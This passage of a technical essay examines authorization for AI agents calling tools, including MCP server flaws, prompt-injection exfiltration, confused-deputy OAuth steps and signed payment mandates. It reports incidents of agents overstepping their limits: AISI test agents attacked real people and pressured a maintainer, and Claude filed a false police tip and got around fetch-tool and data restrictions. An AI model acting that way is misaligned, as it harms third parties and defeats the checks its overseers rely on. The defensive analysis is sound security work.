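The main drawback is that every system needs its own version of the procedure. A gateway can apply one limit to dozens of tools, but a shop with separate systems for orders, stock and loyalty points has to build keys, versions and locks three times. Saltzer and colleagues acknowledge that leaving a function to the applications makes a network simpler but can increase the total work, because each application has to supply its own version.

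The running overhead is smaller. Each refund adds a key record and an outbox row, and the lock affects only other work on the same order. The lock is brief as long as the order system never holds it while waiting for a payment provider or a language model. Keys take up space, so services eventually delete them. The Universal Commerce Protocol's shopping cart rules require keys to be stored for at least 24 hours, according to a reply in raghunathapalle's Google developer forum thread, *Agentic commerce integration using apigeex*. Only the business rule and the version protect an agent that retries after its key has expired.

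Some changes don't justify such an elaborate mechanism. Saltzer and colleagues point out that banks audit their accounts anyway, so a low-overhead method that makes coordination errors rare may be better than a high-overhead one that eliminates them. That seems right for labels on support tickets, where a nightly comparison could find and repair mistakes. It is less convincing for refunds, because the shop may have to ask customers to return money.

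Older systems often have no version numbers. The shop can sometimes compare values instead, changing the order only if the refunded amount is still what the agent saw. This works for refunds because that amount normally only rises, but it is less reliable for values that can change and change back, such as an order's status. A database rule that the refunded amount can't exceed the amount paid also helps, because it applies to every program that writes to the database, including those that developers are reluctant to modify.

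Munjal recommends setting absolute values where possible, since `set_quantity(7)` is safe to repeat, unlike an instruction to add one. But without a version test, setting an absolute value can erase other people's changes. If the agent sets the refunded amount on order 1042 to $30, it erases the record of the colleague's $50. In Munjal's example, two calls read an empty list of tags at the same time, each writes back a list with one tag, and the later write erases the tag "urgent".

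Some systems can't be changed, perhaps because another company runs them. The shop can put a service in front of such a system to handle the keys and locks, but this works only if everyone uses the service. If the support team still logs in to the old system directly, the service is another checkpoint with the same gap that let the colleague's refund go unnoticed.

### Errors that agents misread

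A correct refusal helps only if the agent responds to it sensibly, and status codes alone are too vague to ensure that. In OpenAI's tests, a 409 means the agent reused a key with different parameters. In an API guideline from the software company Infusionsoft, a 409 can mean the first request is still running, while a reused key with different contents gets a 422. An agent that follows the wrong convention might keep resending a request that can never succeed, or create a new key for a refund that is still in progress, which could pay the customer twice.

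The Universal Commerce Protocol therefore gives each error a severity as well as a specific code. The agent can fix a "recoverable" error itself, such as a badly formatted phone number. Other errors require it to hand the checkout over to the buyer, either because the merchant needs information that the agent can't submit or because the buyer has to approve the order. Ordinary code in the harness can act on these labels without relying on the model to interpret a sentence.

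A model can respond wrongly even to a clear error. After the order system refuses the $80 refund and reports that $30 is left, a model trying to finish its task may request $30. The order system would accept that request because the amount and version are now correct. But if the colleague's $50 was the agreed settlement, the customer is owed nothing more. After such a refusal, the harness could require the agent to read the order's history, or it could pass the case to a person, before allowing a request for a different amount.

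## Does a permission agreed in advance limit what the agent does?

A permission agreed in advance effectively limits which tools an agent can call. If a shop never connects its agent to a tool for deleting customers, no attachment can cause the agent to call it. The permission is much less effective at limiting what the agent does with the tools it has. Several incidents and published security flaws from 2025 and 2026 led, or could have led, to unapproved results through a folder, server or connection that someone had approved.

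These cases went wrong for different reasons, so a check that would have stopped one would often have missed another.

### Folder limits with a bug in them

The Model Context Protocol project publishes example servers, including a filesystem server that lets an agent read and edit files on the user's computer. The user lists the allowed folders. The server checked each path and refused any outside those folders, so the list was supposed to enforce the limit, unlike a root, which was only guidance.

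*Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, traces the flaw to a text comparison in which the server tested whether the requested path started with the name of an allowed folder. If Ana had allowed `/home/ana/invoices`, the path `/home/ana/invoices-private/tax.pdf` would also have passed, because it starts with the same characters.

The security company Cymulate reported this flaw and a second one involving symbolic links, which are folder entries that lead to another place on the disk. A link inside an allowed folder could lead to any file, and Cymulate showed that an attacker could then run code. Cymulate also says the first flaw gave unrestricted access outside the folder, which seems too strong. The entry in a public register of security flaws, GCVE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), limits it to paths that begin like an allowed one, and lists no known exploitation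 at the time. The record for the second flaw, as reproduced by Intruder, lists the same corrected versions, so one update fixed both.

This mistake is evidently easy to make. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-31848* (2025) records a similar comparison of path prefixes in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is on the client side of the connection.

Ana's permission was correct, and a narrower one wouldn't have helped, since even a single allowed folder had the same vulnerability. A checkpoint between the agent and the server would have caught the first flaw if it worked out the real location of each file, as CapScope does. It would have caught the second only if it ran on the same computer and followed the link. The operating system can make the surest check because it controls the files. If the server runs under an account that can't open Ana's private folder, an attacker can't use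 either bug to get into it.

### A configuration that changed after approval

Cursor, the coding tool, can start MCP servers listed in a project's configuration file. Each entry gives a name, a command to run on the user's computer, and any arguments. Cursor asks the user to approve a new entry before running it.

Check Point Research found that Cursor tied the approval to the entry's name alone. A colleague with access to the shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for others to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor would run the new command without asking again the next time those people opened the project. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54136* lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected. An attacker needed permission to change the shared project, or some other way to edit the file on the victim's computer.

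According to The Hacker News (2025), Check Point reported the problem on July 16, 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 later that month. Cursor now asks for approval whenever somebody modifies an entry.

The fix is also a permission agreed in advance, but the user approves a particular command, and the approval lapses when that command changes. The approval covers only the text of the entry, however. If the entry says "run `start-server.sh`", somebody can rewrite that script without changing the entry, and the approval will still stand. Similarly, an edit to Lee and Lee's list of field classes changed what an agreement allowed without changing its wording. The fix also relies on developers to read each new prompt, and many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed often approved actions without close review.

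A gateway that inspects tool calls would have missed the attack, because Cursor ran the command while starting the server, before any tool call was made. The harness could have caught it by checking every program it starts. The shop's order system would not have detected the command, which ran on a developer's laptop, but it could still have blocked anything the attacker then tried to do to the orders.

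### Tools that are harmless until somebody combines them

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent can read private data.
- It also reads content that an attacker could have written.
- It has some way to send information out.

The shop's support agent meets all three conditions. It reads customer records, opens attachments and sends emails, and the manager had a good reason to approve each of those. An attachment could contain an instruction to email the customer list to an outside address, and the agent could follow it using only calls that she had allowed. Removing any one condition stops this kind of theft, but a support agent that can't read messages, look up customers or reply isn't much use.

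The "way out" can be hard to recognize. Loading a web page sends its address to whoever runs the site, so an agent can leak a secret by putting it in the address. Willison describes a checkpoint that Anthropic uses to guard against this in the Claude chat application. The tool that loads pages accepts only addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned, so the model can't compose its own. Willison thought the checkpoint was well designed, but in July 2026 a researcher, Ayush Paul, found a way around it and got Claude to leak personal information.

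In January, Willison (2026) reported that an agent restricted to a list of approved sites could still be made to leak its user's files. The list included Anthropic's API, and the security company Prompt Armor showed that hidden instructions could make the agent upload the files there under the attacker's account, where the attacker could collect them. The list didn't prevent this because it didn't specify whose account the agent could use.

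The third view helps little here, because Anthropic's interface received a valid upload from a paying customer and nothing indicated that the files belonged to somebody else. The files' owner had also given the agent permission to read them. The best place for a check is the harness, which could block outgoing messages once the agent has read both private data and a stranger's text, or require that uploads use the company's own account.

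Coding agents have a similar problem with longer sequences. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes an attack that began with a request to summarize a web page. In the mode that Claude Code now uses by default, the agent chose each step without asking the user. Each step was a reasonable response to the one before it, but nobody approved the sequence as a whole.

### Calls that create new access

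Some permitted calls return a new account, a password or a rented computer, any of which may let the agent do things it couldn't do when the manager wrote her list. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines how to control this.

In the paper's main example, an agent may spend $20 on one isolated computer that can only read data. The agent places an order within the budget and the provider delivers, but the credential gives administrator rights. Checks on the price, order, scope and receipt would all still pass.

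Zhu and Wang prove that no check limited to such records can be reliable. Suppose two orders produce identical records, but one returns a read-only credential and the other an administrator's. A check that uses only the records must treat both orders the same way, so it either lets the administrator's credential through or blocks the harmless one.

They also show why a list of permitted rights can't express some sensible policies. Suppose the shop will let an agent read sensitive data or publish material outside the company, but not both. A list that contains both rights allows an agent to hold them together, and a list that leaves one out forbids that right even on its own. Michalak's rule that each delegation may only keep or narrow the list doesn't help, because a helper that keeps both rights hasn't widened the list.

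The policy therefore has to test everything the agent would hold at once. Zhu and Wang write this test as Φ(*H*), where *H* includes the agent's existing access, the proposed addition and the connections between them. They require that if Φ accepts *H*, it also accepts any smaller or more restricted version of *H*, so removing access can never make the agent violate the policy. The test can also set numerical limits, such as one helper agent at a time. The count covers all current grants from the same issuer to the same controlling party under the same policy, so an agent can't get a second helper by obtaining a second grant.

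In practice, a trusted program called a broker stands between the agent and the provider:

1. The broker approves and places the order.
2. It keeps whatever comes back in a vault that the agent can't open.
3. It asks the provider what the new resource can really do.
4. It applies Φ to the agent's access with the new resource added.
5. If the result is acceptable, the agent gets a handle but never the credential itself.
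6. The broker checks again each time the agent uses the handle.

Returning a purchase doesn't necessarily cancel the access that came with it. If an agent gets its money back and the credential still works, another purchase would fit within the budget but exceed the limit of one active credential.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 60 constructed cases covering paid services, usage quotas, computers, credentials and helper agents. It accepted all 20 safe cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Six simpler checks, including one that read only the amount and one that read only the OAuth scope, accepted all 60 because Zhu and Wang built every case to satisfy them. Zhu and Wang state that the result isn't a failure rate for real products.

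A further test used client code from two real coding agents and a local system for running isolated programs. Both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a program without authorization. But the calls came from a script, so the test doesn't show how well the design restrains a language model that tries other routes. It also excludes agents that can run arbitrary commands or reach the network directly. In the most general case, no procedure can decide whether an agent will ever obtain a given right, so Zhu and Wang restrict the design to a fixed set of resource types.

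Running a full sequence seems fast, at about two milliseconds, not counting storage, network time or the provider's own work. Getting the information the broker needs would be harder. Zhu and Wang checked 32 published message formats and other items, from MCP, Agent2Agent, two commerce protocols and a benchmark, for 39 facts the broker needs. Of the 1,248 possible entries (39 for each item), 1,230 were missing. A shop would have to write a separate connection to each provider to find out what its credentials allow.

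An advance permission for the purchase wouldn't stop the agent from receiving the administrator credential, and neither would a checkpoint that inspects only the outgoing call. A checkpoint that inspects the returned result could. The provider can also help by requiring separate permissions for the purchase and the credential. Amazon's cloud service, for example, requires one permission to start a computer and another to attach a particular role to it. But if the agent got P from another company, the provider can't tell that this agent should never hold R and P together.

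### Internet access that AISI granted for downloading tools

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a set of cybersecurity challenges in which agents tried to break into simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access so they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the model developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do.

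In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the simulated networks and acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

No agent broke out of its isolated environment or attacked AISI's own systems. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has for something outside its task. He contrasts it with a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it.

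The distinction is useful, but AISI's grant was less definite than it implies. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or deceive people, because AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models trained to behave well. Some prompts were also misconfigured, so agents believed they couldn't solve the challenge within its intended scope. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents did the same in some runs with adequate instructions.

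A written prohibition might not have been enough anyway. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation with Mythos 5, the Anthropic model responsible for most of the actions. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other companies.

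The incident also contains a real example of acquired access. An agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and agents in later runs found the messages and used the accounts. Ending the first agent's internet access would not have deleted those accounts. Zhu and Wang's broker would not have detected them, because the agents had a direct connection to the network.

The clearest success here supports the third of the three views. The software project required a maintainer to accept any change, so the agent could propose malicious code but couldn't add it. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance and that the margin was narrow. The project's rule also didn't protect the people who received deceptive messages. A checkpoint could have blocked those messages, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. Its security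 team stopped everything within about an hour of noticing unusual network traffic.

AISI is now adding such monitoring and finer network controls, and will require a reason each time it grants internet access. In its follow-up, AISI (2026) also says that a test environment has to prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

### Incidents do not give a rate

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that figure doesn't estimate how often agents misuse their access. The runs were divided very unevenly among seven models:

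| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A different mix of models would have changed the total. The runs also influenced each other, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. The agents worked under unusual conditions, with a hard hacking task, open internet access and no misuse filters. AISI does not say how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

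The other cases are even less useful for estimating a rate. A security flaw listed in a register shows that something could have happened, but not how often it did. Companies can only report the incidents they detect, and nobody has counted the ordinary tasks in which an agent with the same access did nothing wrong.

### Claude and the web forms

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several further cases from the company's tests and internal work, some involving websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged that they had minimal real-world impact and notified the agencies.

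The best-documented case involved a police department's website. In July, Anthropic assigned its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to work on "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. One page had a form for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model filled it in with an invented sighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's limits, which barred the model from buying anything, opening or logging in to an account, giving out personal details, or sending anything destructive. But Anthropic acknowledged that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions."

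The grant was therefore broader than its purpose. The instructions covered five kinds of harm, and a false tip arguably wasn't one of them. The police marked the tip as spam and didn't pass it on for investigation, but only after the form had accepted it. A public tip form has to accept messages from strangers, and checking the caller's permission can't establish whether anyone saw a suspect.

More complete instructions might not have solved the problem. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step. A harness that blocked submissions would have prevented both incidents, regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions.

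In Anthropic's other categories, by contrast, somebody had set a limit and Claude found a way past it. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own page-loading tool. The limit on the page-loading tool was a checkpoint, while the limits on the server and the data belonged to the systems that owned those resources, so the checks described by both views can fail.

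### Would narrower grants have been enough?

Those who favor settling permissions in advance have a good reply to much of this, which is that the grants were careless. AISI gave its agents the whole internet when they needed to download some tools. Anthropic let a model submit forms on random websites. Narrower and shorter grants would have prevented several of these cases before any checkpoint or outside system had to intervene:

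| Case | A narrower grant | Would it have worked? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem server | Fewer folders | No, each allowed folder had the same flaw | Less useful agent, with no real gain |
| Cursor | Approve the exact command | Yes, unless the change was in a script the command runs | A new prompt after each edit |
| Upload to an approved site | Allow only the company's own account | Yes, if some component reads the account in each request | Inspection of outgoing traffic |
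| Unexpected administrator credential | Forbid calls that create new access | Yes | The agent can't set up services |
| AISI's test | Allow downloads and block everything else | Probably | A less realistic test |
| False police tip | Block form submissions | Yes, if software enforces it | Tasks that need a form fail |

AISI and Anthropic seem to agree with part of this reply. AISI no longer treats internet access as a default, and Anthropic turned off live access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works, according to Bot Mutiny. Both also work on monitoring, so neither relies on narrower grants alone.

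The reply is strongest when a task doesn't need the dangerous access at all. For example, little is lost if a model that practices on random websites can't submit forms. The reply is weaker for the shop's support agent, which needs private data, strangers' messages and outgoing email. The manager could split the work between agents so that none has all three, but then some component has to control what they pass to each other. Narrow grants can also block legitimate work, as they did in Santos-Grueiro's experiments when PORTICO couldn't grant temporary access.

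Each narrower grant in the table is easy to write in hindsight, but AISI had not expected agents to use the internet against real people. A grant that allows only what the task needs is safer than a list of prohibitions because its author doesn't have to imagine every kind of misuse. The author does have to know what the task needs, which is hard when an agent chooses its own steps.

Most of the rows with a "yes" also depend on a component that reads each request and can refuse it. For example, many sites handle downloads and posts at the same address, so a network control that allows only downloads can't tell the two apart by address alone. In practice, a grant this narrow needs the kind of checkpoint recommended in the second view, with the manager's limits as its rules.

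Granting permissions for shorter periods would have made less difference. This addresses lingering authority, in which a permission outlasts the stage of the task that justified it, and only the Cursor flaw resembles that. Even with that flaw, if approvals had expired after a week, the attacker would still have had a week to replace the command. The agents in AISI's test and the model on the police website acted during the task, when they were still supposed to have access.

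## Does a valid caller mean an authorized operation?

Knowing which program sent a refund request doesn't establish that the refund should go through. The shop's own agent could be acting for the wrong customer, or on instructions that somebody planted in an attachment. Many servers don't identify the program at all. They authorize access once, save the result, and carry out requests from anyone who can reach them.

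### Servers that authorize once

Suppose a server posts messages to a company's Slack workspace. It logs in with the company's Slack token when it starts, then posts whenever a program calls its tool. If a stranger's agent can reach the server over the network, the agent can post as the company too. Slack receives a request with a valid login, even though the stranger never sees the token.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion, and they found a published Slack server that works this way. To measure how common it is, they built MCPAuthChecker, a program that examines a server in three steps:

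1. It finds the tools. Developers differ in how their code gets from a `tools/call` request to the function that does the work, so MCPAuthChecker recognizes seven ways of registering a tool and locates the function behind each one.
2. It follows each function through every function it calls, looking for sensitive operations such as running a command, opening a file or contacting another service. Along each path it looks for authorization checks, and records when they run and whether they depend on the caller.
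3. If a path contains authorization code but its effect is unclear, MCPAuthChecker starts the server and calls the tool. If the call succeeds with no refusal or login prompt, the saved authorization was enough.

Huang and colleagues validated the program on 100 randomly chosen projects, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript:

| What it looks for | Found (Python) | Found (JavaScript/TypeScript) | False positive rates |
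|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 94.1% | 100% | 7.4% and 8.0% |
| Authorization checks | 92.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% and 4.8% |
| Sensitive operations | 94.0% | 96.0% | 9.0% and 8.0% |

The middle row matters most. When MCPAuthChecker misses a check, a safe server looks insecure, and when it reports a check that isn't there, an insecure server looks safe. The researchers report no separate error rate for the harder judgment of whether a check is tied to the right caller. They also used no real credentials, which limits what the third step could confirm about servers that log in to outside services.

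They ran MCPAuthChecker on 6,137 servers from public repositories and judged 2,846 of them insecure, or 46.4%. Adding up their figures for each category of server gives this breakdown:

| Pattern | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enforces authorization on each call | 2,554 | 47% |
| No authorization check | 1,279 | 24% |
| Checks once, then reuses the saved result | 242 | 4% |
| Checks while running, but relies on saved state or partial checks | 1,639 | 30% |

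The insecure patterns overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The breakdown also covers only about 5,400 servers, of which 53% are insecure. The 46.4% therefore seems to come from counting the missing 700 or so as secure.

The third row matches the Slack example most closely, and it has by far the fewest servers. The largest insecure group is the most loosely defined, since it includes servers whose checks "may be inconsistently applied" from one call to the next. The study is therefore better evidence that servers often lack a proper check on each call than that they typically authorize once and don't track the caller after that.

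Of the 66 servers in the breakdown with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, 43 were insecure, a higher share than among obscure servers.

### What the 46.4% does not show

Many MCP servers are meant for one person on one computer. The client starts the server as a local process and communicates with it through standard input and output (stdio), which other machines can't reach. Under the Model Context Protocol, such a server takes its credentials from the environment. It can therefore log in once and never check its caller, so MCPAuthChecker would presumably count it as insecure.

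The attack that Huang and colleagues describe requires a remote agent that can reach a server somebody has already authorized. Their sample includes both local and networked servers, but they don't give separate figures, so the study doesn't show how many of the 2,846 are open to the attack. A local server can also become exposed later if someone connects it to a network gateway.

The study also counts code repositories, not running services. About 85% of the projects had 50 stars or fewer, and some of these may have no users. On the other hand, a server in the "secure" row checks its caller on each call but might still let that caller refund any order in the shop.

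Huang and colleagues found firmer evidence of danger in a smaller check of 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars each. Eight of the projects (9%) had serious authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server. Developers already knew about two of the flaws and had fixed a third, and the researchers were still working with the maintainers of the other five.

Huang and colleagues blame the way developers implement servers, not the MCP specification. Their proposed fix ties each caller to a session during the opening handshake, which MCP has since removed. The sample code has a more basic problem, because it reads the token from the server's own file and compares a stored client ID with a name passed in at the start. A stranger who knows the right name would apparently gain access. Under the current protocol, the server should instead verify the access token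 that arrives with each request.

### Tokens meant for another service

A genuine token may have been issued for a different service, so an MCP server must reject any token that doesn't name that server as the audience, or intended recipient. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, this protection works only if the authorization server supports binding tokens to an audience.

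The shop's MCP server also has to call the order system. MCP forbids it from simply forwarding the agent's token, a practice called token passthrough. The server has to log in to the order system as a client in its own right, with a separate token.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains the reasons. If the order system accepted the agent's token, a client could send the token directly to the order system and bypass the MCP server's rate limits and other checks. The order system's logs could attribute requests to the wrong program, which would make an incident hard to investigate. If the MCP server forwarded tokens without validating them, someone with a stolen token could use the server as a relay.

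Separate tokens create a problem if the MCP server uses one account for every request. The order system can no longer identify the person on whose behalf the server is calling, so it can't limit a refund to one customer.

### A proxy that reuses the user's consent

The official guidance describes a confused-deputy attack in which every token is valid and has the correct audience. Suppose the shop's accounting service doesn't support MCP, so the manager reaches it through a proxy, an MCP server that passes requests on to it. The accounting service knows the proxy by one fixed client ID, whichever MCP client is using it. The manager approved the proxy once, and the accounting service left a cookie in her browser so that it wouldn't have to ask again. An attacker can exploit this:

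1. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives an address of their own for the login result.
2. The attacker sends the manager a link that starts a login for that client.
3. She clicks, and the proxy sends her browser to the accounting service under its usual ID.
4. The accounting service finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
5. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address.
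6. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can now use the accounting service as the manager.

The secret that normally makes a stolen code useless doesn't help here, because the attacker's own client started the login and holds the secret.

The accounting service had the manager's consent for the proxy but not for the attacker's client behind it. A proxy with a fixed ID must therefore get the user's consent separately for each client that registers with it, before sending the user to the other service. Its consent page has to name the client, list the access the client requests and show where the tokens will go. If the proxy uses a cookie to record the user's answer, the cookie must be tied to that client.

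### A handle and its caller

A server can also identify a caller correctly and still act on somebody else's data. As Alexander points out, handles inevitably end up in chat logs, prompts for subagents and text that people copy and paste, so a server with a login should check the handle and the caller together on every call. In Google Docs, for example, anyone can copy a document's ID from its web address, but they still need permission to open the document.

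The official guidance suggests that the server store each basket under a combination of user ID and handle, taking the user ID from the verified token, never from the request. If another user sends the same handle, the server finds no basket.

MCP's official Python library did not make the equivalent check for session IDs. It verified the token on each request, but then selected the session by its ID alone, without checking that the caller was the one who had opened it. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, anyone with a valid token and another client's session ID could send messages into that session. With the newer web transport, the attacker also received the reply.

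The session IDs were long and random, so an attacker would have had to find one in a log or on the network. MITRE's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026), the official record, rates the flaw at 7.1 out of 10, and as of July 16 it listed no exploitation. Version 1.27.2 of the library records who opened each session and treats anyone else's request as if the session didn't exist. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33946* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the official Ruby library that let an attacker with a session ID take over the stream of data going to the victim.

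Even the corrected Python library may treat everyone who uses the same hosted application as one caller, because they can all share one OAuth client. To tell them apart, the server also has to read the individual user from the token, and the developer has to set that up.

The July version of MCP has no sessions, so servers that adopt it don't have this particular weakness, but a developer can make the same mistake with handles.

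Servers without a login are an exception because they have no caller identity to compare. The Python flaw gave attackers nothing new on these servers because they had never kept clients apart. Anyone who has the handle gets access, so Alexander recommends giving it at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. Relying on the handle alone may be acceptable for access to a basket but not for issuing a refund.

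### The right agent with the wrong request

Checking the handle and the caller together works well when each caller has its own data. But the shop's support agent serves every customer. If the order system checks order 1042 against the agent as the caller, the check passes, as it would for any other order.

Suppose a hidden instruction in an attachment gets the agent to refund someone else's order as store credit to the customer's account. The token passes every check, the order has money left to refund, and the request looks like two hundred others the domain receives that day.

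This best supports the second view, because the harness, unlike the order system, has a record that the case concerns order 1042. Sending the order system the identity of the customer the agent was helping, through the MCP server, would be useful only if the model hadn't supplied that identity.

But the harness has to work out from the conversation what the customer wanted. A rule that ties each case to one order handles order 1043. It doesn't help when a customer asks for $8 back on order 1042 and the model requests $80, because catching that error requires interpreting her words.

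Supporters of the third view, on which the domain decides, answer that the customer can state her decision to a program that isn't a language model, and that a signed record of the decision can accompany the request. The order system then only has to compare two amounts, so it doesn't need the conversation.

### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The most developed version of this idea is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists, among other problems, how a merchant can be sure that an agent's request reflects what the user really wants. Google has since contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops login standards.

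AP2 uses signed records called mandates. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the user present runs roughly like this:

1. The merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
2. The agent prepares the mandates and passes them to a trusted surface, a screen that ordinary code controls.
3. The user reads the details and approves them. This produces a Checkout Mandate, which covers what she is buying, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how she pays.
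4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the company that holds her payment details, and gets back a credential for this purchase.
5. The agent sends that credential and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which checks them and completes the sale.

Both mandates contain a digital fingerprint of the merchant's checkout. If the agent swaps an item or the price changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and the merchant must refuse. The protocol treats an agent as a potential attacker, so all these checks have to run in ordinary code, even at a merchant that uses a language model to communicate.

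The user can also approve a purchase in advance, such as a certain pair of shoes if the price falls below $100. She signs an open mandate, which contains her conditions and identifies the agent's key. When the agent finds the shoes for $95, it signs a closed mandate for that checkout and presents both mandates. The merchant checks that the checkout meets her conditions. Although she gave permission in advance, the domain receives it in a form it can enforce.

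One rule still relies on the agent to comply. After presenting an open mandate, an agent must not present another until it has received a rejection. Otherwise, it could use one approval to buy the shoes from two shops. Neither shop would know about the other, but the credential provider could see both payments, so it is better placed to enforce the rule.

Mandates are also optional in commerce. According to Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates*, they apply only when the business and the agent's platform both declare support. So whether an order comes with proof of the user's decision depends on capability negotiation, and a business that wants this proof every time has to turn away platforms that don't offer it.

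### The $80 refund with a signed request

AP2 has no mandate for refunds, but the shop could design one along the same lines. Before the agent requests the refund, the customer would see a page with the order, the amount and the card that will receive the money. Her approval would produce a signed record like this:

```json
{
  "type": "refund_request",
  "order_id": "1042",
  "amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "80.00" },
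  "pay_to": "original_card",
  "customer": "c-583",
  "agent_key": "key-of-the-support-agent",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T15:10:00Z"
}
```

The order system would verify the signature, confirm that customer c-583 placed order 1042, and compare the record with the agent's request. The shop's MCP server could already ask the customer a question through elicitation, but a client can answer it automatically. A signature from a screen the shop trusts is much harder to fake than that answer.

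The shop may not need mandates for its own website. AP2's designers note that when the user approves a finished checkout in person, an ordinary purchase page that communicates directly with the merchant can often do the same job. The customer could log in, open order 1042 and press a button to confirm $80. The order system would save her confirmation and let the agent complete only what she had confirmed.

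The confirmation still has to pass through several of the shop's programs to get from the web page to the order system. Transaction tokens, a design from the Internet Engineering Task Force's OAuth working group, are meant for this. When a request comes in, the shop's internal token service issues a short-lived signed token. The token records on whose behalf the request is made and any details that mustn't change on the way, and each program passes it to the next.

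For the refund, the token would name the customer, order 1042 and $80. The harness would attach it to the agent's call, and the MCP server would pass it to the order system. This doesn't break MCP's rule against token passthrough, because the transaction token is meant for every program in the chain and the MCP server still logs in with its own credentials. The token also restores the customer's identity, which can be lost when each program logs in separately.

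The shop has to issue the token when the customer confirms, before the model chooses any arguments. If the token service took the order number and amount from the model's request, it would sign any errors in them.

Requiring a signed request would change the outcome in some cases but not others:

| What went wrong | Check of the agent's token | Check of the customer's signed request |
|---|---|---|
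| The customer confirmed $8, and the model requests $80 | Passes | Refused, because the amounts differ |
| An attachment leads the agent to refund a stranger's order | Passes | Refused, because the stranger confirmed nothing |
| The customer falsely claims that her lamp arrived broken | Passes | Passes, because she did ask for the refund |
| A thief has taken over the customer's account | Passes | Passes, because the confirmation came from her account |
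| A colleague has already refunded $50 | Passes | Passes, so only the balance test can stop it |

The third row reflects that a customer can decide to spend her own money but can't decide that the shop owes her a refund. Her signature shows that she asked for the refund, but the shop must still decide whether to pay, either by its own rules or through the manager.

### What a signature leaves open

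A valid signature proves that someone with the right key signed the contents and that nobody has changed them since. AP2's documentation goes further and promises a "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent". But a user's signature shows approval, and people approve things they haven't read. In AP2 the agent writes the mandate that the user sees, so a misled agent can put the wrong item in it, and the user has to notice. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often approved agents' actions without close review, and there is no obvious reason why shoppers would be more careful.

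The signature may come from an agent provider instead of the user. AP2 lets a merchant accept signatures from providers on a list it trusts, and the same provider may also run the trusted surface. The merchant then relies on the provider's claim that the user approved the purchase. That claim could still be useful in a dispute, because the provider can't easily deny having made it.

Open mandates leave more room for error because the user approves conditions rather than a specific purchase. If she asks for two concert tickets near the stage for under $1,000, the agent might buy seats behind a pillar that satisfy every condition. AP2 reduces this risk by requiring the agent to restate what it thinks she wants, and by letting the merchant bring her back to confirm when the request is vague.

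The agent signs the closed mandate in such a purchase, so relying on that signature assumes the agent is still the program the user trusted. *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents* (Hawkins, 2026) points out that a key works just as well for a compromised or secretly modified agent as for an intact one. The proposal, an individual draft and not a standard, is meant to tie permission to spend to reviewed software, but even reviewed software can follow an instruction hidden in an attachment.

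Signed requests suit refunds because a refund is a single decision with an amount, and the customer is usually there to confirm it. But the support agent mostly looks up orders, searches past cases and drafts replies, and no customer will sign for each of those calls. The harness is still the better place to stop mistakes in them, such as a reply that contains another customer's address.

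## Does an earlier check still hold when the action runs?

A customer's signed request can't show that order 1042 still has $80 left to refund, because a colleague may have refunded $50 since the agent checked the balance. Programmers have dealt with this problem, known as a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, for decades.

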